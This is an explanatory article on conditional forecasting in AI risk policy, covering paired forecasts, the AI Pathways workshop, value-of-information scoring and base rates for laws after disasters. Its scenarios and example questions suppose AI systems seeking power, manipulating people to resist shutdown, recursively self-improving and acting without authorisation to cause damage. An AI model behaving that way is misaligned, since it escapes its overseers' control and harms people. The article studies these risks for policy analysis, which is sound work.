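# Conditional forecasts in AI risk analysis: how policy responds to events, and how risk responds to policy

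## Two linked kinds of forecasting question

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Analysts of AI risk use such forecasts mainly to think about policy, meaning laws, technical rules and agreements among AI developers that might make a disaster less likely. They ask two kinds of question. The first is how governments and firms respond to events. For example, how likely is the United States to limit the computing power used for AI if an AI system has caused a serious accident, and how likely if none has? The second is how the risk responds to policy. For example, how likely is some grave outcome with that limit in force, and how likely without it?

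### Conditional probability and the conditional pair

The probability of an event A given an event D, written P(A | D), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that D happens:

P(A | D) = P(A and D) / P(D)

Suppose a forecaster pictures the next five years in 100 equally likely versions. A serious AI incident happens in 20 of them, and in 5 of those 20 the government then passes a licensing law for large AI models. The government also passes the law in 4 of the 80 versions without an incident. The probability of the law given an incident is therefore 5/20, or 25%, and the probability of the law given no incident is 4/80, or 5%. Overall, the law passes in 9 of the 100 versions. That 9% is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5%), so it has to lie between them. The probability of an incident given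 the law is a different number, about 56%, because 5 of the 9 versions with a law had an incident. Reporting that 56% as the chance that a law follows an incident would be a bad mistake.

The 25% and the 5% are a conditional pair, which is two forecasts of the same event, one assuming that a condition holds and the other assuming that it does not. The forecasting platform Metaculus made conditional pairs a standard question type in February 2023. It calls the condition the "parent" question and the event to forecast the "child" (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). In the announcement's example, users put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. Two people who agree on how likely each event is may still disagree about how strongly the two are related, and a conditional pair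 shows that disagreement.

Metaculus scores only one half of each pair. If Bing misses the 5%, Metaculus scores the "if not" forecasts as usual and discards the others. For policies that governments seldom adopt, the discarded half will usually be the one that assumes adoption.

Such pairs predate the Metaculus feature. Before the 2020 US election, the research organisation Ought posted a series of them on the same site, including a pair on how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2021 if researchers did or did not run a human challenge trial by February of that year. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought gave two reasons for the exercise. First, every decision already contains a conditional forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Second, a forecaster who answers both questions can see the effect her numbers imply, and may find that she does not believe it.

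The same discipline can change the overall forecast. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first gives some final event a 10% chance without much thought. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the final event is with and without it. Averaging the two conditional figures, as in the licensing example, yields 13%. The forecast changed without any news because the first number was a rougher summary of what the expert believed.

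### Development, policy, outcome

Three letters are enough to state both kinds of question. D stands for an intermediate development, an event on the way to something graver, such as an AI accident or a new capability, to which governments or firms may respond. When the event is harmful or alarming but well short of catastrophe, people in the field often speak of a warning shot. A stands for the policy, which can be a law, a rule or a coordinated action by AI developers. T is the terminal development, the late outcome that the analysis is ultimately about. The first kind of question then compares

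P(A | D) with P(A | not D),

and the second compares

P(T | A) with P(T | not A).

The policy is the link. It is the event to forecast in the first pair and the condition in the second.

An analyst uses the first pair of forecasts to estimate when a policy has a chance. If the two figures are close, the policy's prospects depend on something other than the development, and an advocate who waits for an incident is probably wasting time. If the policy is unlikely in quiet times but fairly likely after an accident, advocates have reason to prepare a draft beforehand, since attention may not last long. In a live example on Metaculus, D is a capability and involves no harm. In July 2025, the forecast for US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 was 30% if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if they do not, with 52 people forecasting.

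The second pair is about whether the policy is worth having. A wide gap between the two forecasts makes the policy a candidate for effort, while a narrow one suggests that the effort should go elsewhere, even if the policy would be easy to pass. T can be a date rather than a yes-or-no event. In another Metaculus pair, twelve forecasters estimated when AI systems would become capable of developing AI software. Their estimate was July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026 and April 2027 if it did not, so they associated the restriction with a delay of about fifteen months. The United States did not impose the restriction, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" half, and the July 2028 estimate can't be checked.

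Much larger groups have answered questions of the second kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that "pragmatic mitigations" are in place. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic result, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, only five risks exceeded 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Some of this drop could come from the choice of threshold, since a risk that falls from 11% to 9% is no longer counted. The researchers also warn that small changes in their severity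 scale could move individual risks across the threshold.

It is less common to ask both kinds of question about the same policy, though a measure does little good if it has no chance of adoption or would not reduce the risk. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, from the forecasting organisation Swift Centre, presents policy work as two predictions, what the future is likely to be and how an intervention would change that likelihood, and criticises policy reports for rarely making either explicit. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a pilot that goes further and combines the two numerically. Language models play the stakeholders in a policy dispute, and each reports its stakeholder's stance on the measure and how much AI matters to that stakeholder at the time. A model playing the government weights these reports by electoral power and returns a probability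 of adoption. The researchers multiply this probability by a coded score for whether the measure would be effective once in force.

The pilot also includes a version of the first pair. When its designers moved a frontier-licence bill that had been vetoed in reality to one week after a catastrophic AI attack, the simulated probability of adoption rose to 0.82. In all five cases of this type, the prediction flipped when they reversed the decisive incentive. This shows that the simulation at least reacts to the right inputs, but it is weak evidence about governments, because the designers chose which incentive was decisive and then changed it.

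### The AI Pathways workshop

The clearest small example of the two pairs in combination comes from AI Pathways, a two-day workshop in 2023. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The workshop aimed to identify, for US policymakers, which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. Aldred (2023) published the results that May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*.

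The organisers began with scenarios. They wrote four sketches of the world in 2030, which differ in how fast AI advances, in whether one actor or several end up in front, and in whether companies and countries cooperate or compete:

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to stop at systems not much stronger than GPT-4, and laws and institutions enforce the limit.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental body controls a single, arguably superintelligent system and supports an agreement that prevents rivals.
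- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing it.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, people drop out of the loop, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Subject-matter experts then named indicators, meaning developments that would push the world towards one scenario or another, and ranked them with the organisers. For the twenty or so most important indicators, they identified US government policies and coordinated actions by leading laboratories that might affect them, and turned these into forecasting questions, most of which took one of the two forms above. Teams of technical experts and policy experts made the forecasts. Each team included at least one of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, whom the platform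 selects for their record of accuracy.

The story behind one scenario, "The Pause Perdures", shows why the organisers thought in these terms. To make the scenario concrete, its group imagined terrorists in 2026 using a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries with both genuine and fabricated material. Resignations follow, then suicides and an assassination. When investigators uncover the campaign, the news coverage moves governments towards a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation. China is reluctant at first but complies because its chip supply depends on doing so. The blackmail campaign is D, the treaty is A, and T, the arrival of much stronger systems, does not happen. The paired questions were meant to supply what a story like this lacks, an estimate of how likely each step is.

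The main paired figures are these. The last column gives the workshop's forecast for the condition itself.

| Event to forecast | Condition | If it holds | If it does not | Chance of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | Moderate AI catastrophe before then | 30% | 10% | 80% by 2030 |
| Recursive self-improvement through agent "wrappers" | API restrictions | 67% | 90% | 7% by 2027 |
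| Recursive self-improvement through agent "wrappers" | Both API restrictions and model export controls | 60% | 90% (one or neither) | 5% by 2027 |

Compute restrictions would limit how much computation may be used to train an AI model. A "moderate AI catastrophe" is a disaster, or several within 30 days, that draws a public statement of concern from at least one senior official, such as a head of state or foreign minister, of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. This is milder than the name suggests, which helps explain how the participants could give it an 80% chance by 2030 but give a 2% chance to a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

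The other two rows reflect a worry from that spring. Programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had begun to wrap a language model in software that calls it repeatedly, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Recursive self-improvement here means that such an agent rewrites its own wrapper, becomes more capable, and uses the added capability to rewrite it again. The API restriction would stop language models from calling their own API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Export controls, as the workshop used the term, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a stated level of power. The report gives no date for the self-improvement forecasts.

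The 10% in the first row could be either the forecast for a world without the catastrophe or the overall forecast. Aldred writes of a higher chance of restrictions, "30% versus 10%, if a moderate AI catastrophe occurs before then", which fits both readings. The table uses the no-catastrophe reading, which is more natural because the workshop asked about policies conditional on "whether or not" a development occurs. Under either reading, restrictions are more likely if the catastrophe occurs. An overall forecast lies between the two conditional forecasts, so if 10% were the overall figure, the forecast without a catastrophe would be lower still and the gap wider.

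Another pair of forecasts concerned a side effect of compute restrictions, more actors at the frontier of AI. Participants gave a 68% chance of more than ten such actors in 2030 with restrictions and 51% without them, partly because the top laboratories could no longer pull ahead through computing power alone. More laboratories could make the race fiercer, but the group that discussed this thought the slowing of capabilities would probably matter more.

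Most unconditional forecasts for policies were low. Participants gave a 15% chance to restrictions on computing capacity by 2027, 15% to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 16% to a US-China treaty on mutual transparency about such runs by 2030. They thought action by companies was more likely, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027.

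About 20 people made these forecasts, but on average only five or six answered each question. Each published figure is the median of those few answers, so it could move noticeably if one or two participants changed their minds. Aldred asks readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily shift them. The forecasts also date from 2023 and concern the systems and politics of that year. The United States had adopted no compute restriction by the start of 2026. The forecasts are now useful as an example of a small, complete set of paired questions with numerical answers.

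### Seeing a policy adopted and putting it in place

The fall from 90% to 67% may overstate or understate the risk that API restrictions would remove, because P(T | A) describes the worlds in which the policy comes about for any reason, and those worlds may differ from the rest in other ways. A government that restricts AI may well have been frightened by a recent accident, for example, and the accident may be evidence of how dangerous the technology has become. Aldred nonetheless comes close to treating the fall as the policy's effect, calling a higher chance of such a policy "potentially a high impact intervention". Metaculus counts the possibility that one factor drives both events as a good reason to create a conditional pair, and amanda@ought concedes that it is hard to disentangle where the causality comes from. Someone deciding whether to push for a policy needs P(T | do(A)), the usual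 notation for the probability of T if the policy were put in place from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. This may equal P(T | A) or be very different from it. The workshop's questions had the form of P(T | A), though some participants may well have had P(T | do(A)) in mind when they answered.

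## Choosing and wording the questions

An analyst who wants paired forecasts about a policy first picks the terminal development, T. She then looks for events and policies that would change the probability of T, and writes criteria for each that are exact enough for a stranger to decide later whether it happened. Finally, she sets the dates so that the event comes before the policy and the policy comes before T.

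T comes first because the other events matter only in relation to it. Human extinction from AI by 2100 may worry people most, but a forecaster will wait decades for a score, and any one law passed in the next few years would have little influence on it. A million deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack within five years is easier to connect with a particular law, though it leaves out most of the ways AI could go wrong. An analyst with enough time should probably use one outcome of each kind.

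### Searching for events that would change the forecast

Finding good candidates for D and A is harder, and most projects ask a few experts for suggestions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic search, interviewing 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

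Each interviewee first gave a probability for T, defined here as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability the most. The interviewee listed several, chose the best one or combined a few, and gave a new probability of T assuming the event had happened. Two more rounds followed for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of yes-or-no events leading to T, with the probability of T revised at each step.

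A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions, drafting several versions of each idea. The writers compared how much of the original meaning each version kept, which unusual cases it would wrongly include or exclude, how easily someone could determine the answer, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They also moved a threshold or dropped a condition when an event had become nearly certain or nearly impossible, because people learn little from the answer to such a question.

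Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely, duller ones. The preset years were too late for people who expected fast progress. The interviewers also regretted not asking how likely each event was. McCaslin and colleagues now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

### Measuring how informative a question is

To decide which of the 75 questions were worth keeping, McCaslin and colleagues estimated each one's value of information. In decision theory this phrase usually means how much better a decision would turn out if one knew the answer. Here it means how far the answer is expected to move a forecaster's probability for T. For an intermediate event C, which may be a development or a policy, the formula is

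VOI = P(C) × KL[P(T | C), P(T)] + P(not C) × KL[P(T | not C), P(T)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event, with new probability q and old probability p, it is

KL[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the forecast does not move and grows as q departs from p. The formula therefore weights the size of each possible revision by the chance of having to make it. A forecaster who already thinks T almost impossible has little left to learn, so the researchers divide the result by the largest value it could take for that person, which is the value of learning the truth about T itself:

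Maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs. The same forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% overall, and at 10% if such a shutout occurred.

- The chance of extinction if it does not happen follows from the other three figures: (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
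- The divergence is 0.367 if the answer is yes and 0.00015 if it is no.
- The value of information is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020.
- The maximum for a person who starts at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question captures about 25% of it.

That is a very high score for an event with a 1-in-200 chance, because half of the extinction risk this person forecasts lies in the worlds where the event happens. If the same forecaster thought another event was 50% likely and would raise the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.11%, that question would score about 0.06% of the maximum.

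Eight superforecasters screened the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. In longer surveys, with about 20 minutes per question, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated random subsets of a shorter list. The scores below are average shares of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
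|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of accounts, voting, travel or other basics, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
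| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| US limits on computing capacity before 2050 (platform question) | 0.13% | not asked |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that passes demanding tests of knowledge and programming. It is "aligned" if safety tests and researchers' assessments indicate that it is pursuing the goals its developers intended.

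Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The 6.34% and the 0.13% both belong to the later group.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening for informativeness, done partly by the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. People on those platforms often forecast an event because it is interesting in itself. The result is good evidence that deliberately searching for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, but weaker evidence that long interviews are the best way to search.

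The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. No difference between two questions' average scores was statistically significant, and the top score of 6.34% depends heavily on a single respondent. The 3.55% below it also depends heavily on one of its eight respondents, the forecaster in the worked case, whose answers gave a score of 25% while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same forecaster's answers to the identically worded question gave a score of 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03, though for the later dates it was 0.99.

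How informative a question seems also depends on who is asked. The experts gave extinction an average probability of about 17%, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. The study's ratings included no unworried experts or worried superforecasters, so it can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion. The experts found the later questions much more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum against 0.63%), which makes the disagreement harder to settle soon. In August 2024 the institute opened the extinction question to the public, with four of the most informative indicators and a conditional pair for each, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). More forecasters would make the averages steadier but would not show whether people can forecast this far ahead.

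### An informative event may offer no leverage

A high score means that the answer would change a forecaster's mind. An analyst assessing a policy needs to know whether changing the event would change the outcome, which the score doesn't measure. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. For example, learning whether a cheap, extinction-level pathogen is feasible could tell a forecaster a lot about the danger, but the answer depends largely on biology, which a government can't change by law.

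An event can raise the forecast risk by showing that the world is more dangerous, or lower it by provoking a useful reaction. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of basic services than if it did not. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Aldred accepted that such a warning shot would be evidence of greater danger, but pointed out that it could also frighten governments and developers into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have expected this kind of harm to provoke little useful reaction. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants, in which the forecasters most concerned about AI lowered their estimate of the risk when asked to assume that warning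 shots had killed many people or caused great damage. If the two effects cancelled out, the event would score zero, even if both were large.

The reverse case, in which a question scores low even though the policy would greatly reduce risk, matters more for policy. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of T at 10% and thinks a certain law would halve it, but gives the law a 2% chance of passing. The value of information is then only 0.1% of the maximum, because the forecaster already expects the law to fail, and learning that it did would barely change the forecast. An advocate who could raise the law's chance of passing might still find it well worth the effort. The score of 0.13% for the compute question is therefore a poor reason to dismiss compute restrictions. Forecasters may have thought the restrictions unlikely or ineffective, or they may have reacted to loose wording, and the score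 alone is not enough to tell which.

The top-rated question has a related problem. It combines a disaster (D) with the failure of the world's response (roughly, not A), so a yes is bad news about both. Forecasts of the joint event can't be used to estimate how much a better response would have helped. To estimate that, the analyst has to ask separately how likely a given response is after the disaster and how likely T is with and without that response.

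Value of information is still a good way to choose D, provided the analyst replaces T with A in the formula to find events that bear on a policy's prospects. In the licensing example of the previous section, a serious incident had a 20% chance, and the law had a 9% chance overall, 25% if an incident occurred and 5% if not. The incident question has about 10% of the maximum possible value of information about the law. For choosing A, the size of the policy's effect matters more, and a low chance of adoption should not remove a policy from the list at this stage.

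### Writing a complete set

Once the events are chosen, each needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it happened. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes letting conditional forecasts trigger regulation, so he wants them to be as specific as prediction market contracts. His template has five components: the condition, the outcome with its severity threshold, the time horizon, the geographic or population scope, and the causal role of the AI model. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause.

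The table below applies the template to a set of linked questions. The million deaths, the safeguards and the causal test follow Abaluck's example, and the other details are illustrative. The last row goes beyond the template, which does not cover the second half of a conditional pair.

| Component | How policy responds to an incident | How the outcome responds to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | During 2027, the release of a pathogen kills at least 10 people, and a government inquiry reports by the end of 2028 that an AI model played the causal role below | The law described in the middle column is in force on 31 December 2029 |
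| Outcome and threshold | A US federal law obliges every company selling access to a model trained with over 10^26 operations to block dangerous biology requests, verify customers who make high-risk ones, and offer the riskiest functions only to approved users. A named agency can fine offenders and has completed at least one inspection | A biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | Signed after 1 January 2028 and in force on 31 December 2029 | Between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2034 |
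| Scope | Incident anywhere in the world; US federal law only | Anywhere in the world; human deaths only |
| Causal role | Access to an AI model was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially. The law counts whatever prompted it | Access to an AI model was necessary or contributed substantially, whether or not the law covered that model |
| "If not" half | No such incident during 2027 | No federal law requires any of the three safeguards on 31 December 2029 |

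The law counts regardless of what prompted it, because requiring it to be a response to the incident would force someone to judge the motives of Congress. Comparing the two halves of the pair already shows how closely the law and the incident are associated. T includes deaths caused with models the law does not cover, because a customer whom an American company turns away may find a foreign or freely downloadable model. If those deaths did not count, the law would get credit for danger it had only moved elsewhere.

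The separate windows keep the events in order, but an event that happens too early can void a pair. If Congress passed the law within weeks of an incident in mid-2027, the first pair would have to be void. An attack that killed a million people before 2030 would void the second.

### Faults of timing and wording

Several of the published questions lack these precautions and have problems as a result. One is the question on aligned AGI, which the experts rated the most informative of all. Its condition is that no aligned AGI exists by 2070, but its outcome, extinction, can happen at any time before 2100. If AI destroyed humanity in 2060, there would very probably be no aligned AGI in 2070, so the condition would hold because the outcome had already happened. Part of the question's high score could come from this overlap. Starting the window for the outcome only after the condition has been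 settled would prevent it.

The top-rated question has a smaller timing problem. All its parts must occur by 2050, but a panel has two years after the disaster to judge whether the world's response was adequate. If the disaster happened in late 2049, the panel could decide after the deadline, and two honest people could resolve the question differently.

Conditional questions often name a policy without specifying its enforcement. Under the platform question on compute, any federal, state or local legal limit on the hardware available to a person, project or company counts, even a county rule that nobody checks. A forecast conditional on such a policy averages over token and serious versions. If a yes has a four in five chance of coming from a policy that does nothing, and a one in five chance of coming from one that halves the risk, the forecast for T falls by only a tenth. A reader could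 easily conclude from this that compute limits hardly work. The model law above therefore requires at least one completed inspection and an agency with the power to fine.

Forecasters also need to know what the "if not" half of a question means. For a compute cap, "not A" could mean no rules, a strict licensing law instead, or a cap that passed a month too late. The AI Pathways workshop had this problem in its forecast for API restrictions and export controls together. Participants gave 60% for both policies and 90% for "one or neither", although they had given 67% for API restrictions alone. The aligned-AGI question has the same flaw. On average, the superforecasters thought extinction less likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while the experts thought it more likely. The superforecasters may have pictured a world without any AGI. Abaluck's example would have the same problem as half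 of a pair, since "not deployed without safeguards" covers both deployment with safeguards and no deployment.

The model set handles this by comparing the full law with no federal requirement. This leaves out laws with only one or two of the safeguards and laws that no agency enforces. Those cases need a third forecast. Without it, the overall probability of T can fall outside the range between the two conditional probabilities, so the analyst loses the simplest check on whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent.

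Thresholds cause trouble when they measure something other than the harm. Whether an event counted as the workshop's "moderate AI catastrophe" depended on a senior official publicly stating concern. That test could count a trivial incident that alarmed a nervous minister and miss a serious accident that a government kept quiet. Worse, a statement of concern is already part of a political response. Officials who make one are more likely than others to favour restrictions, so some of the gap between 30% and 10% for US compute restrictions may reflect a government that was already inclined to act. A threshold based on deaths or a sum of money would avoid this political bias.

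A numerical threshold can also be too loose. The question on power-seeking is satisfied if developers try to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it tries to manipulate people into acting for it. The wording doesn't exclude behaviour during tests, so an ordinary safety evaluation that ended with the model being withdrawn could count as a warning shot. The question on people shut out of basic services was written more carefully, with real figures beside several of the thresholds for comparison. For example, the threshold for restrictions on movement is 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, and the figure beside it is the size of the US No Fly List in 2016, which was 81,000 people. A forecaster can see from this that the threshold requires restricting far more people than the list ever has.

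## Estimating how policy responds to an event

To estimate P(A | D), a forecaster starts with a base rate, the share of comparable past events after which governments adopted a comparable policy. There have been too few AI accidents to calculate one, so she must take it from other fields and adjust for how the AI case differs from the average.

### Laws after disasters in other fields

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden calamity that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their policy field. Interest groups often mobilise afterwards, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. But an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared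 earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that only some of them changed policy, depending partly on whether a strong coalition for change already existed.

When a law does come, the lag varies widely. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and the United States enacted a law funding science education eleven months later. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed on 18 August 1990, almost seventeen months later, although Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability since the 1970s. Similar events can also lead to different policy outcomes. The Senate rejected wider background checks four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook school in December 2012, but a federal gun law became law 32 days after the school shooting at Uvalde in May 2022.

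Most of these cases ended in a law, which is partly why they are easy to remember, and this makes them a poor source for a base rate. A forecaster needs a list of events chosen without regard to what followed, and also needs to know what governments did where no such event occurred.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, made that comparison for natural disasters in 85 countries. They took governments' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of their progress on 22 disaster-planning activities, and compared the change between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms and other hazards of the earlier period. About 74% of the countries improved, but those with more frequent or more severe events than usual for them improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Someone who looked only at the badly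 hit countries might have wrongly credited the disasters for the improvement. The result held whether the hazards were measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events. Chile and Japan were both rich countries that had suffered unusually heavy losses, but Chile made one of the largest improvements in the sample and Japan made almost none.

This is a reason not to assume that a worse disaster brings a stronger response, but it is a weak base rate for AI. The ratings are self-reported and measure gradual administrative progress, whereas forecasts about AI policy usually concern a statute that imposes duties on an industry. Oil spills and chemical accidents are closer comparisons than floods because they give legislators a company to blame.

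When estimating a base rate, the choice of which past cases to use can matter more than the counting. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated whether a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. The organisers gave them data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past AI developments, so the base rate depends heavily on whether the future system is more like a megaproject or a past AI development. The participants' average answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%, and their estimates hardly changed during the workshop. An analyst should therefore work from two or three plausible base rates instead of one.

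### Adjusting for the case at hand

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster wants the probability that, by the end of 2028, the US will enact a law letting a federal agency block the release of a dangerous AI model. The condition, D, is that an AI agent acting without authorisation does at least $1 billion of damage in the United States in the first half of 2027. The probabilities and multipliers below are illustrative, but the political facts are real.

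A forecaster might list twenty industrial accidents that dominated the American news and find that, after five of them, Congress passed a substantial law within two years. That gives a base rate of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. She would then multiply the odds by a factor for each way the event in question differs from the average of the twenty. She would use odds because multiplying them can't push the resulting probability above 100%.

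**Bills already drafted.** *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills that were in Congress at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Few industries have had legislation this close to ready before an accident, so she doubles the odds.

**Who holds office.** Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. The president is the bigger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. If every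 member voted, overriding his veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. She therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4.

**Industry opposition.** Several heads of AI companies say governments should supervise development, but AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. She treats industry opposition as average.

By definition, an AI agent is responsible for D, and investigators could probably trace the agent to a company. Having someone to blame would justify raising an estimate based on floods, but not this one, because most of the twenty accidents it is based on also had an obvious culprit.

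An incident in the first half of 2027 leaves 18 to 24 months to pass a law by the end of 2028, slightly less than the two years used in the base rate. The question also has to specify that the law be enacted rather than in force, because most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, would take effect only 18 months after signing. A question that required the full law to be in force by the end of 2028 would exclude any version signed after June 2027.

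| Consideration | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 5 laws after 20 accidents | | 0.33 | 25% |
| Bills already drafted | × 2 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Favourable Congress, opposed president | × 0.4 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Industry opposition about average | × 1 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Blame about as clear as usual | × 1 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Slightly shorter window | × 0.9 | 0.24 | 19% |

She can check the 19% another way. If she thinks there is a 45% chance that both houses would pass the bill after such an incident, and a 40% chance that the president would then not block it, the answer is 18%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations depend on the same guess about the president. With a multiplier of 0.2 for the officeholders, the first method gives 11%, and with 0.8 it gives 32%. She can also count the same fact twice when she combines multipliers, because legislators,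 for example, draft more bills when they expect a friendly Congress.

She also needs to estimate the probability of the law if the incident doesn't happen. In June 2025, with seven months left, the consensus forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was a 1% chance that Congress would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026. At that rate, the probability over two years would be about 3%. Congress has since changed hands and has bills before it, so she might raise this to 5%. If the incident itself is 15% likely, the overall probability of the law is 0.15 × 19% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 7%. Forecasters on the page for Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025) gave a 25% chance to a looser event, the adoption before 20 January 2029 of any federal law, regulation or executive order that mandates safety checks for AI models. A law with power to block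 releases should be less likely than that, so her 7% is at least compatible with their 25%.

A forecast of an international agreement would need different adjustments. The newsletter The Option Space reviewed past warning shots and found that they led to agreements under conditions such as clear attribution, direct harm to several countries, aligned political incentives and a solution ready to deploy. It concluded that AI incidents may not readily meet these conditions.

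### The workshop's forecasts against the record

In 2023, AI Pathways participants estimated a 30% chance of compute restrictions by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe occurred and a 10% chance otherwise. The United States had restricted no training runs by the start of 2025 or the start of 2026, so the outcome is no whether or not "by 2025" includes that year. No disaster before the deadline clearly met the definition of a moderate catastrophe, so only the 10% forecast can be scored. The definition is loose enough that someone could argue one did, in which case the 30% forecast would be scored instead, against the same outcome.

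The 30% estimate still looks high given the lags above. The participants answered about nineteen months before the start of 2025, so a catastrophe halfway through that period would have left Congress and the administration about ten months to act. Aldred reports that the participants repeatedly argued that a shock would bring support to proposals that were then politically unacceptable. That is a reason to expect the agenda to change, but it isn't enough by itself to expect a law within ten months.

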